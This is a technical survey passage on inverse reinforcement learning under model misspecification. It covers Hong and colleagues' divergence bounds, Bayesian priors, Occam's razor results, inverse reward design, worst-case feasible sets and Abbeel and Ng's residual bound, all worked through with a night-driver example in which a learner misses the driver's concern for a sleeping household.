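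Hong and colleagues describe a reward by a list of parameters θ from a set Θ. For the night driver, θ could be the weight on a minute. The policy π\*(a | s; θ) gives the probability that a person with parameters θ takes action a in state s, and π̃(a | s; θ) is the learner's model of this probability, usually the Boltzmann model. The learner uses maximum likelihood, so it returns the parameters θ̃ under which π̃ makes the observed actions most probable. The error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ\*. Hong and colleagues would have preferred to measure the performance of a policy trained on the learned reward. They use the parameter error instead because a learned reward is meant for new environments, and in some of these a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in performance.

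Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's Assumption 1 is that exactly one θ\* explains the data best under the true policy. They call this rather strong and make it because they regard identifiability as a separate problem. They also assume, without comment, that the true parameters θ\* are in Θ, which matters more for omitted features. It means that the learner can represent the true reward, so any mistake must be in the human model π̃.

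They measure that mistake with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single state is

D(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σₐ π\*(a) log [π\*(a) / π̃(a)].

It is 0 if the two policies agree, and it is large if the person often takes actions that are improbable under the model.

### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Theorem 2 applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any ε > 0. In each case, there is a demonstrator whose policy is within ε of the model in every state and for every reward, yet the learner's squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two points of Θ. (If the learner's estimate lies in the middle of Θ, no point is that far away, and the right fraction is a quarter.) The error is not due to unlucky data, because every observed action is the one that the demonstrator was most likely to take.

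The proof constructs the demonstrator from the observed data. It picks a reward θ\* far from the learner's answer θ̃. For every other reward, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts. For θ\*, the proof raises the probability density in a very narrow interval around each observed action to the highest value that the model reaches anywhere. As a result, θ\* explains the data best, but the learner still returns θ̃ because its model doesn't include these spikes. The spikes are so narrow that they contain almost no probability, which keeps the divergence below ε.

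Hong and colleagues give an example with actions between 0 and 1, where people with a θ near 1 favour high actions and people with a θ near 0 favour low ones. But people with a θ below 0.001 are also a billion times too likely to choose from a tiny region around the action 1. A learner that sees somebody choose 1 infers that θ is close to 1, when it is in fact close to 0.

A driver with such a bias would have an extreme preference for one exact speed but would like a very slightly higher speed no more than other drivers do. The preferred speed would also have to be the one in the learner's records. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction also needs continuous actions, since a choice between two routes leaves no room for such a narrow spike in preference.

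### The bound

Theorem 3, the good news, rules out such spikes by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in θ. With a single parameter, this means that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every state and action, the second derivative of log π(a | s; θ) with respect to θ is at most −c. As θ increases, the probability of an action can rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise again. Under this assumption,

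E ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E [D(π\* ‖ π̃)],

where the expectation on the left is over datasets. The one on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits, with both policies evaluated at θ\*. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a better human model gives a better guarantee.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same inequality. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the demonstrator's choices. The learner picks the θ̃ that minimises L, and L curves upward at a rate of at least c, so L(θ\*) is at least L(θ̃) + (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². L(θ) also equals the divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the model at θ, plus a constant independent of θ. Because a divergence is never negative, L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) is at most the divergence at θ\*. Together, these two inequalities give the bound. This argument uses only the curvature of the learner's model, whereas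 Hong and colleagues' proof uses the curvature of both policies.

Two corollaries bound the divergence for particular biases. In both, |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest size of a reward. In Corollary 4 the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and the assumed probabilities of what an action leads to:

D ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

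In Corollary 5 the demonstrator is short-sighted and discounts at γ\*, while the learner assumes γ̃:

D ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

These bounds are loose when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a γ of 0.98, a one-point error in a probability (51% instead of 50%) gives a bound of 200 on the divergence. Assuming a γ of 0.99 when the true value is 0.98 also gives a bound of 200. For comparison, if the model predicts that a driver will take a route 12% of the time and the driver takes it 88% of the time, the actual divergence is about 1.5.

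Corollary 5 is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a slightly wrong discount rate can lead to a very wrong reward. Their counterexamples require two different rewards that produce the same behaviour, and Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming strong log-concavity. If two values of θ gave the same policy, every action would have to be more probable at the value halfway between them, and the probabilities there would add up to more than 1.

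### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small divergences go with small reward errors under natural biases. Their first tests used three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a goal and a nearer "waypoint" with a smaller reward. Agents moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner knew everything about the reward except the goal's value, which was 3, and tried 64 values between 1 and 4. One group of simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, so they went past the lava to the goal even where the waypoint was the safer choice. Another group discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. For both biases, the reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

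The second setting was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways. Others had not finished learning the game, and Hong and colleagues varied how much they had trained. Again, when the divergence was small, so was the error.

Each half-trained demonstrator had a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator that keeps learning while the learner watches, and notes that earlier work on modelling people's suboptimality assumed a fixed policy.

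Hong and colleagues also tested real behaviour by having ten people play a version of Lunar Lander with simplified controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the "true" human. The learner's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. As the share of the human policy rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell. A second test kept the model fixed at optimal and made the demonstrator gradually more human, and it showed the same relationship between divergence and error.

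This is decent evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the spikes of Theorem 2. But the human test is weaker than it sounds, because its best model is the policy that generated the data, so the error for that model was bound to be small. In every experiment, the learner had to infer only one number, whose true value lay in the range it searched. Hong and colleagues varied beliefs, foresight, training and the mixture of policies, but they never removed from the reward anything the demonstrator cared about.

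### Skalse and Abate's objections

Skalse and Abate first object to the squared distance. Like any plain distance, it can be large between two rewards that rank all routes alike and tiny between opposite rewards, such as weights of −0.001 and +0.001 per minute. A small error by Hong and colleagues' measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is safe to optimise, so Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead. Hong and colleagues had listed better measures of reward similarity as future work.

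The next objection is to uniqueness. In most real cases, many rewards fit the data equally well, so Assumption 1 fails.

Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity opaque and complain that Hong and colleagues leave open whether to expect it in typical cases. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes more rewarding. However, they found a three-by-three grid where a natural policy violates the condition, because going up from the centre is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

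The assumption is more demanding than the chocolate example suggests. Suppose the learner has weights for both minutes (m) and households (h) in the driver's choice. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of taking the long route at the household junction depends only on 2m − h. Adding 1 to m and 2 to h leaves it unchanged, so there is no curvature in that direction and c is 0. The quiet pair would remove this ambiguity by identifying m, but the assumption requires curvature in every state separately. (The short argument above needs curvature only on average over the states that the demonstrator visits, so a weaker assumption would do.) Even with one weight, the Boltzmann model has a positive c only if the weight stays within some range, because at extreme weights the driver's choice is nearly certain and the curve flattens.

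Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

### Treating the household as a quirk

Theorem 3 does not apply directly to the minutes-only learner, because no weight on minutes alone can express the driver's reward, so Θ contains no true θ\*. The theorem does apply under the same redescription that fitted the omission into Skalse and Abate's framework. This treats the true reward as −1 per minute and the driver's reluctance to drive under bedroom windows as a fixed quirk of behaviour, worth 4 points.

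At the household junction, a driver with this quirk and a weight of θ per minute takes the long route with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(2θ+4)). The learner's Boltzmann model leaves out the 4 and predicts 1 / (1 + e^−2θ). At the true θ of −1, these come to 0.88 and 0.12. The divergence is

0.88 · ln(0.88/0.12) + 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ 1.52.

The learner fits the observed 0.88 with θ̃ = +1, so the squared error is 2² = 4. This is the largest possible error if weights range from −1 to 1.

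The bound also depends on c, a lower limit on the curvature under both policies. For a choice between these two routes, the curvature is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the long route. In the learner's model, p stays between 0.12 and 0.88, so the curvature is at least 0.42. With the quirk, a driver whose θ is +1 would take the long route 99.75% of the time, which lowers the curvature to 0.0099. So c is 0.0099, and the bound is (2 / 0.0099) × 1.52, or about 309.

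The theorem holds, since the error of 4 is below the bound of 309, but the bound is useless here because the range of weights already limits the error to 4. Much of the slack comes from hypothetical drivers who enjoy long journeys. A version of the argument that uses only the learner's curvature of 0.42 lowers the bound to 7.3, which still rules nothing out because it is above 4.

The quirk makes no difference in the quiet pair, so adding that pair, with equal data from both junctions, halves the average divergence to 0.76. The learner infers a weight of 0, with a squared error of 1. The theorem's bound is then 154. The tighter version is 3.6, which now excludes some weights, but only those very close to +1.

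A more serious problem arises when the human model improves. Suppose a designer notices that this driver avoids bedroom windows and builds that habit into π̃. The divergence is now 0, the learner correctly infers −1 per minute, and the error is 0.

| What the learner sees and assumes | Divergence | Learned weight per minute | Squared error | Bound from Theorem 3 | A car using this weight at the household junction |
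|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household pair, quirk not modelled | 1.52 | +1 | 4 | 309 | takes the long route |
| Both pairs, quirk not modelled | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 154 | is indifferent |
| Household pair, quirk modelled | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | takes the short route and wakes the household |

As the guarantee improves, the car's behavior gets worse for the people in the house. With the worst human model, the car avoids waking them only because its learned reward favors long journeys. With the perfect human model, it wakes them to save two minutes, because the model treats the driver's concern for them as a bias and filters it out. Theorem 3 bounds only the error in the minutes weight, since θ has no weight for the household.

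The driver's choices can't show whether the 4 points are a quirk or a value, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour at every junction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes a related point about what it calls behavioural misspecification, where the observed policy doesn't come from the assumed decision model. The model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner cannot work out both the reward and the behaviour model from a single dataset by choosing the simplest overall pair. Somebody has to decide beforehand which of the driver's habits count as values, and Hong and colleagues' theorem assumes this decision has already been made.

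### How bad are ordinary mistakes about people?

Theorem 3 guarantees a small error when the divergence is small, but real human models may not be close enough for that to help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied the case where they are not. They simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an illusion of control by changing the equation that a rational planner solves, one part at a time. The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, and a learner applied Bayes' rule to 64 candidate rewards, which always included the true one.

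When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one of Hong and colleagues' grid examples, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter their plans, so the learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Modelling the right kind of bias often made inference much better, even if the assumed strength was wrong, which fits the paper's conclusion that better human models improve inference.

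A human's bias can help the learner infer the reward if the learner models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information from watching, where 1.39 would have identified the reward. A driver with a short-term bias, who planned only three steps ahead, behaved differently under different rewards, and the learner gained 0.70 nats.

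A learner can also be wrong about the options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, if the night driver doesn't know that the 8-minute route exists, they will always take the 10-minute one, and a minutes-only learner will again infer that they prefer long journeys, even though no household affected the choice.

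Freedman and colleagues tested this in four grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one randomly generated set, and the robot assumed the choice came from another. The researchers measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. When both sets contained the best possible demonstration and otherwise only overlapped, average regret was about zero. When the person's set lacked the best demonstration and lay entirely inside the robot's set, average regret was 0.23. When the person's set lacked the best demonstration and also included options the robot didn't know about, average regret rose to 2.06, and in one case regret was nearly 25. In the worst of these cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

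They also proved that some mistakes of this kind cancel out. The expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely with the true and assumed sets swapped. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. As in Chan and colleagues' simulations, the robot's prior always included the true reward.

### Different dynamics, and an expert with a nearby reward

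A demonstrator may also live in a slightly different world from the learner, for example by driving a car with different handling. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a maximum causal entropy learner that knows how often an expert visits each state and looks for a policy that reproduces those frequencies in its own environment. Let d be the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities. Compared with a learner whose expert acted in the learner's own environment, the loss in true value is at most

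γ R_max d / (1 − γ)².

This bound limits the performance loss in the learner's own environment, but not the error in the reward, which according to Skalse and Abate can be large even when the dynamics are only slightly wrong. Like Corollary 4, the bound is loose over long horizons. With γ = 0.98 and a one-percentage-point error in a probability, it allows a loss of 49 times the largest reward, and no policy can be worth more than 50 times that reward.

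Viano and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that trains the learner against an opponent, which takes control with a small probability at each step and makes the worst available move. The learner therefore has to find a policy that would work in a range of similar environments. In four gridworlds and a fifth environment with a non-linear reward, the standard method got worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's. The robust method performed almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward, although it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when there was little mismatch. Users have to choose the opponent's strength, and too weak an opponent gives little protection. The theory uses one feature for each state, so it omits no information contained in the states.

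The more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also deals with differing environments. Its learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to find a reward that also works in others. The main results assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts on it with a known degree of randomness. An appendix relaxes the second assumption. It allows the expert to be mistaken about the task, as long as some other reward in the learner's class explains the expert's behaviour in every available environment and is close enough to the true one. The learned reward then performs as before, up to constant factors and an extra loss proportional to the value the expert loses by acting on the wrong reward. More demonstrations cannot remove this loss. If the learner is wrong only about how random the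 expert is, this loss grows at most with the square of that error.

The two rewards count as "close enough" only if the distance between them, counting only differences that could affect behaviour in the available environments, is at most 1/R, where R grows with the square of demonstration length. With the settings of the paper's experiments (100 steps, and features and weights of size at most 1), R is 202,000, so the two rewards may differ by only about 0.000005.

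The night driver does not meet the appendix's condition at any tolerance, because the condition requires a single reward that explains the choices at both junctions, and no reward in the minutes-only class does. If the learner observes only the household junction, +1 explains all the choices, but it differs by 2 from −1, the true value under the redescription.

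## What a wrong prior over rewards does in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

A learner with the right behaviour model and every feature it needs can still start with a poor prior over rewards. Observing varied behaviour usually corrects this eventually, unless the prior gives the true reward zero probability, as it does when a feature is missing.

### Bayes' rule over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that IRL methods returned a single reward when a typical dataset fits many. Their learner keeps a probability for every reward instead. After it sees actions a₁, …, a_n in states s₁, …, s_n, the updated probabilities, called the posterior, are

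P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · … · P(a_n | s_n, R).

Each factor after the prior is a Boltzmann probability with a known β. (The 2007 paper folds the denominators of these probabilities into one constant, although they depend on the reward. The calculations below keep them.)

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner that knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably matter little, and a prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range if a few states are goals. For adventure games, they use a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. All of these priors are over tables that give each state a reward, so apart from a possible cap on the size of rewards, they don't rule out any reward function that can be defined on the states.

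The learner can average the rewards over the posterior and follow the best policy for that average. Theorem 3 in the paper shows that this minimises the expected loss, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested a learner with the wrong prior, giving it a uniform prior when the true rewards were drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the learner still came much closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's original algorithm did. This prior error was mild, though, because the uniform prior gave weight to nearly everything the Gaussian could produce.

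### Two weights and one equation

The night driver shows how a prior error can do more damage. Suppose the learner has both features, with a weight m on minutes and h on households, and the correct β of 1. Unlimited nights at the household junction fix only the gap between the routes:

2m − h = 2.

The true weights (−1, −4) satisfy this equation, but so do (0, −2) and (1, 0). All three fit the data equally well, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, however many nights the learner watches. If the prior is Gaussian, centred on zero, with the same variance for both weights, the posterior mean is the point closest to zero on the line of weights that satisfy the equation, which is (0.8, −0.4).

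So the learner concludes that the driver enjoys long journeys, although its features omit nothing and its prior doesn't rule out the true reward. In the earlier choice between a 20-minute route that wakes five households and a 5-minute route that wakes none, it scores the first at 14 and the second at 4, so it makes the same mistake as the minutes-only learner.

Adjusting the variances does not fix this. If the household weight has r times the prior variance of the minutes weight, and the two are independent, the posterior mean is

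m = 4 / (4 + r), h = −2r / (4 + r),

and m is positive for every r. Moving the centre of the prior does help. A designer who expects people to dislike driving might centre it on (−1, 0), with standard deviations of 1 for minutes and 4 for households. The posterior mean is then (−0.6, −3.2), which has both signs right.

The quiet pair makes all this unnecessary. It fixes 2m at −2, so m is −1 and h is −4, and any prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that point will lead to those values. Data can therefore correct a bad prior only if the prior gives some probability to rewards near the true one and the behaviour identifies the reward.

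A narrow prior centered on the wrong value can take a long time to correct, however. Suppose the prior is flat for minutes but gives the household weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After about 1,300 typical nights at each junction, the most probable household weight is −2, halfway to the true value. With a standard deviation of 0.01, reaching −2 takes about 134,000 nights at each junction. The number of nights needed is inversely proportional to the variance, and if the variance is zero, no number of nights is enough.

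| Prior spread of the household weight | Estimate of (m, h) from the household pair | Estimate from both pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for minutes | (0.8, −0.4) | (−1, −4) |
| A tenth of that for minutes | (0.998, −0.005) | (−1, −4) |
| Zero | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The estimates in the table assume unlimited data, with equal numbers of nights for the two pairs. On the household pair alone, the narrow prior and the omitted feature give almost the same answer. When the second pair is added, one learner recovers the driver's values and the other concludes that the driver is indifferent.

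### What the posterior does when the truth has no weight

A posterior that cannot reach the truth still settles somewhere. Take two rewards R₁ and R₂ that the prior does allow. Each choice the learner sees multiplies the odds of R₁ against R₂ by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that choice. Over many nights, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

D(π\* ‖ π₂) − D(π\* ‖ π₁)

per night. Here π\* is the driver's policy, π₁ and π₂ are the policies that the behaviour model predicts for the two rewards, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hong and colleagues used. If R₁ predicts the driver better, its odds grow exponentially, whatever they were at the start.

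With a finite list of rewards, this means all the probability ends up on the reward with the smallest divergence, or on several if they tie. Robert Berk proved a more general version in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the theory to infinite-dimensional models in 2006. For a continuous range of rewards, the argument does not require the range to include the truth, but it also assumes that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the best-fitting reward and that rewards far from that one fit clearly worse.

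Data usually correct a wrong prior, but for the minutes-only learner they can overturn a correct one. Suppose the designer is very sure that people dislike driving and makes a weight of −1 on minutes a million times as probable as +1. At the household junction, each night multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by about 4.6 on average, so the two weights are about equally probable after nine nights. Further nights favour +1, even though people do dislike driving, because the learner has no other way to explain the detour.

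The best-fitting reward is closest to the true reward only in how well it predicts choices. If 5% of the driver's trips involve the household pair and the rest involve the quiet pair, the minutes-only learner settles on a weight of −0.84, which looks sensible. After 1,000 trips the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.04, so the posterior already gives the true weight of −1 very low probability. A car using the weight of −0.84 would take the route under the bedroom window every time.

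If the driver cares a hundred times as much about the household, with a weight of −400 instead of −4, the best-fitting weight on minutes moves only from −0.84 to −0.82. At −4 the driver already avoids the window on 88% of those nights, and caring more can raise that only to 100%. The fit depends mostly on how often the situation comes up, so a feature of great moral importance that rarely affects a choice will hardly change the learner's estimate.

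### A guarantee with probability 1 − δ

Skalse and Abate prove their conditions for every reward in a set, so the conditions have little bearing on a learner that considers some rewards much more likely than others. In both the 2023 paper and the sensitivity paper, they suggest a way to include a prior. They take a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and assume that the learner returns a reward from this set whenever one fits. If the behaviour model is robust on the set, the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with at least the same probability. The sensitivity paper gives the matching statement for ε-robustness. Their examples of likely sets are sparse rewards and low-complexity rewards.

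This is the closest their framework comes to allowing for an omitted feature, because the true reward can now lie outside the set. But the theorem sets those cases aside without limiting how wrong the learner can be in them, and the user has to supply δ.

In a hypothetical city, 99 drivers in 100 care only about minutes, with a reward of −1 per minute, and the other is the night driver. The likely set is the minutes-only class, δ is 0.01, and the learner watches each driver at the household junction. It infers −1 for the 99 and +1 for the night driver, so it is right 99% of the time, as the guarantee requires. But it is wrong every time it returns +1. The guarantee applies to the learner's accuracy over all drivers and doesn't justify 99% confidence in its answer about a particular driver whose behaviour it has seen.

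If every driver in the city minds waking people and the designer didn't think of it, the true δ is 1. The designer may still have written 0.01, and nothing in the theorem would correct that.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study a learner that chooses where each demonstration starts. It aims for a policy that loses at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, as computed from its own posterior. They bound the expected number of demonstrations by the learner's initial uncertainty divided by the least it can expect to learn from a well-chosen query before it meets this target. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with imperfect demonstrators.

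The probability comes from the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the prior. In the paper's random gridworlds, the true rewards came from the learner's own prior. In the driver example, a learner that has both features but has seen only the household pair doesn't yet know the sign of m, so it has a reason to ask about the quiet pair. The minutes-only learner sees both junctions as the same choice between 10 minutes and 8, so it can reach its target at whichever one it starts with and has no reason to visit the other.

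### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

The set of likely rewards could consist of simple ones, and a preference for simplicity is the usual remedy when data fit too many hypotheses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether this remedy would work when the learner must also infer the behaviour model, which they call a planner. They look for pairs of a planner p and a reward R with p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

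Without a preference for simplicity the search is hopeless. Their Theorem 1 says that every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. They then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and construct three pairs that are hard to beat:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
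- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

A short program can build each of the three degenerate pairs from π. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair a reasonable person would choose is more complex, since it has to describe human biases. These results are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one can always invent a language in which the right pair has a short program.

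They also show that for any planner and reward there is a pair of about the same complexity with the opposite reward, made by negating both. For example, a driver with weights of (+1, +4) who reliably picks the worse route behaves exactly like the night driver at both junctions. The quiet pair recovered the truth earlier only because the learner had assumed a positive β.

Simplicity also doesn't help decide whether the driver's 4 points of reluctance to wake a household are a value or a quirk, because the two explanations contain the same numbers and need programs of similar length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. This applies even to a learner that has every feature.

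### Staying uncertain about what never came up

If the data don't determine a weight, a cautious system could at least act as though it might matter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. In its example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass, and never considers that the robot might meet lava. Taken literally, her reward gives the robot no reason to avoid lava.

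Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume she was more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it leads to, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in that environment under the written reward, treats this behaviour as a demonstration, and runs Bayesian IRL on it. That environment had no lava, so the weight on lava had no effect on behaviour. The posterior over that weight is therefore as wide as the prior, and a risk-averse planner avoids lava.

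The method can be applied to a car choosing the night driver's route. Its designer tests it only on quiet roads and writes a reward of −1 per minute. If the car has a household feature whose weight has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, the tests leave that weight uncertain. A planner that scores each route one standard deviation below its mean gives the short route −8 − 4 = −12 and the long route −10, so the car takes the long route. Without the feature, the planner has no uncertainty about households, so the scores are −8 and −10 and the car takes the short route under the window.

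The experiments suggest that the protection can work even when nobody has thought of the feature, provided it shows up in the robot's raw observations. In two of the four test conditions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain type, including lava. In the other two, the designer never built an indicator for lava, but each terrain produced its own pattern in the raw observations. The robot reasoned over those patterns and still avoided lava.

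So nobody needs to name the omitted feature, provided that something in the learner's inputs changes when the feature is present. A car that learns from camera images might drive cautiously on a street with houses if all its tests were on open roads. But if the test roads also had houses, and the only difference is that people are now asleep in them, the images may be much the same and give the car no reason for caution. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features. Because novelty triggers the caution, an unfamiliar flower bed would trigger it as much as a bedroom.

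### Choosing for the worst compatible reward

A learner can also do without a prior. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) collects all the rewards compatible with the data into a "feasible set", then chooses the option with the smallest loss under the worst reward in that set. Because the true reward is in the set, the true loss can't be larger than this worst-case loss, so the learner can report the worst-case loss as an upper limit on its error.

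In one illustration, the learner doesn't know how Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and it estimates how much she prefers one way of driving to another. The true answer is 0.39, and the algorithm returns 0.2 from six pieces of feedback, with an error bound of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback could have produced an error of about 1.64.

For the driver, suppose the weight on a minute, m, lies between −1 and 1, and the learner has seen only the household pair. The learner must estimate how much better the 20-minute route with five households is than the 5-minute route with none. The difference is 15m + 5h, where h is the weight on a household. Substituting h = 2m − 2 gives 25m − 10, which ranges from −35 to +15. The worst-case method returns the midpoint, −10, with a maximum error of 25. The true difference is −35, so the estimate is off by exactly 25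 but has the right sign, while the zero-centred Gaussian prior gave +10, which has the wrong sign.

The minutes-only learner has just one compatible reward, +1 per minute. It returns +15 with a possible error of 0, but the actual error is 50.

The learner forms the feasible set by removing rewards from its reward class, so the set cannot contain a reward that the learner is unable to express. In their theory, Lazzati and Metelli use a large class, with a separate number for every state, action and time step, so an omitted feature would have to be missing from the state description. Their experiment uses a class in which only three numbers specify each reward. Loosening the constraints, for instance by allowing the demonstrator to be further from optimal, only brings back rewards that were already in the class. Lazzati and Metelli also show that the best reward to return sometimes lies outside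 the feasible set, but that reward is still in the class.

According to the paper's appendix, a stricter assumption about the demonstrator shrinks the set and reduces the error one can measure, but increases the error one can't. Dropping a feature has the same effect. When the learner loses the households feature, its reported error falls from 25 to 0 and its actual error doubles.

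## Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for rewards that the features only approximate

The results so far either assume that the true reward is in the learner's class or set aside the cases where it is not. Abbeel and Ng addressed those cases in 2004, in two sentences at the end of their theory section. They could be brief because they require only that the learner perform about as well as the demonstrator, not that it find out what the demonstrator values.

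### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng call this task apprenticeship learning. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is w · μ(π). Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ̃ the learner's. The two values then differ by

|w · μ_E − w · μ̃| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ̃‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, the values are within ε too. This is true for every such w, so the learner never needs to know which w is right.

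The algorithm finds a matching policy in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, k, and that 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,750 demonstrations.

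Step 2 is inverse reinforcement learning, but the algorithm uses the learned weights only to find policies, and the theory gives no guarantee about the weights themselves. In a driving simulator, one of the authors demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The learner copied all of them, including one that hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the learned weight on collisions was slightly positive.

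The argument also needs no behaviour model and no prior. Abbeel and Ng do not require the demonstrator to be optimal, because the learner matches the demonstrator's feature totals without having to explain them. If the night driver wrongly believes that the household is on holiday, the learner will wake the household as often as the driver does, and the guarantee still holds. The learner must correctly predict the feature expectations of its own policies, so it needs an accurate model or simulator of the environment.

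### Adding a residual

Now suppose that the features capture the true reward only approximately:

R\*(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s).

Here e(s) is the residual, and e_max is its largest size in any state. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm then does worse than the demonstrator by at most O(e_max), but they do not give the constant. It takes four steps to derive:

1. The value of a policy π is w · μ(π) + ρ(π), where ρ(π) is the discounted total of the residual that π is expected to collect.
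2. The demonstrator's lead over the learner is therefore w · (μ_E − μ̃) + ρ(π_E) − ρ(π̃).
3. The part that depends on features is at most ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ̃‖, as before.
4. Each residual total is at most e_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_max / (1 − γ) in size. In the worst case, the demonstrator collects +e_max at every step and the learner −e_max.

Putting these together gives

V(π_E) − V(π̃) ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ̃‖ + 2e_max / (1 − γ).

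The algorithm never uses the true reward, so it still matches the expert's feature expectations when the reward has a residual that the features don't capture. The O notation omits a factor of 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9 and 200 when γ is 0.99.

To apply this to the night driver, let each trip be one time step, with γ = 0.9 from one night to the next. The learner's only feature is minutes. With w = −1, the residual is −4 on a trip that wakes the household and 0 on any other. If the learner matches the driver's minutes exactly, it does worse than the driver by at most 2 × 4 / 0.1 = 80. If the driver minded waking the household as little as three more seconds of driving, the residual would be −0.05 and the loss at most 1.

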